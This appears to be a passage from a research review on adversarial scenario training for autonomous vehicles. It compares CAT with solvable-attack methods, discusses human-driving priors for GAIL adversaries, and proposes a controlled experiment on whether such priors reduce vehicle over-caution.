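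In recorded traffic, solvable attacks beat CAT's by only 1.2 percentage points, well within the spread, and selecting scenes by difficulty brought a larger gain. Mei and colleagues argue that unsolvable scenes make vehicles too cautious, but the vehicle trained with CAT completed more of its route than the one trained on recorded traffic alone. Only 4 per cent of scenes were unsolvable at the start, which may have been too few to do much harm.

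The definition of "solvable" also depends on the expert, which has access to every car's exact future path and so can survive attacks that no real driver could foresee. But the expert responds to threats by braking or accelerating and doesn't swerve, so the method may discard scenes in which swerving would have worked.

A demonstration might help when an escape exists but the vehicle under test can't find it. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a separately trained policy intervenes while the vehicle practises on adversarial versions of Waymo scenes, which the vehicle later has to handle alone.

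### What a GAIL prior could add

A limited search found no study that retrains a vehicle against a GAIL-based adversary, such as the one built by Hao and colleagues. Support for doing so comes from CAT's results and an argument about what the vehicle can predict.

Suppose the vehicle under test is overtaking an adversary in the next lane. If the adversary isn't constrained to drive like a human, it may swerve into the vehicle at any moment, and the only reliable defence is never to drive beside anyone. People usually change lane for a reason, such as a slow truck ahead, and often adjust their speed or drift sideways first. An adversary that stays close to human driving should attack mostly in those circumstances. The vehicle can then learn to leave room when it sees a slow truck ahead of the other car, and otherwise to overtake normally.

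A faulty prior would leave gaps in this training. If the prior rarely brakes hard, like Kuefler and colleagues' policy, the vehicle will get little training in emergency stops. Hao and colleagues skipped scenes in which the traffic initially averaged less than 5 m/s, so their adversary would be poorly suited to training vehicles for traffic jams.

An experiment could settle whether the prior reduces over-caution. Researchers would take four copies of the same vehicle and retrain them for equally long:

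- against an adversary with the prior;
- against the same adversary without the prior;
- against the adversary without the prior, but with fewer attacks, so that the vehicle crashes as often during training as the first copy does;
- in ordinary traffic only.

The third copy is needed because a prior also makes the adversary less dangerous, and a vehicle that crashes less in training might become less cautious for that reason alone. The fourth copy would show how much of any improvement comes from extra practice, which the PAIN experiment could not show.

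All four copies would then face adversaries that none of them had met, including some with different rewards and some that cut in instead of braking. They would also drive in ordinary traffic, where the researchers would record speed, headway, completed trips and how often the cars behind had to brake. The surrounding cars must react to the vehicle being tested, because a car replaying a recorded path would not slow down behind it. If the prior works as hoped, the first copy will crash no more often than the second and third against the unseen adversaries, and will drive closer to normal speed in ordinary traffic. If it drives faster but crashes more, the prior has only made the training easier.

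The tests would need about 2,000 independent runs per vehicle to distinguish a crash rate of 12 per cent from one of 15 per cent. The test sets for CAT and for Mei and colleagues' method contain about 100 scenes each. Each copy would also need several training runs, because results in this field vary so much from one run to the next.
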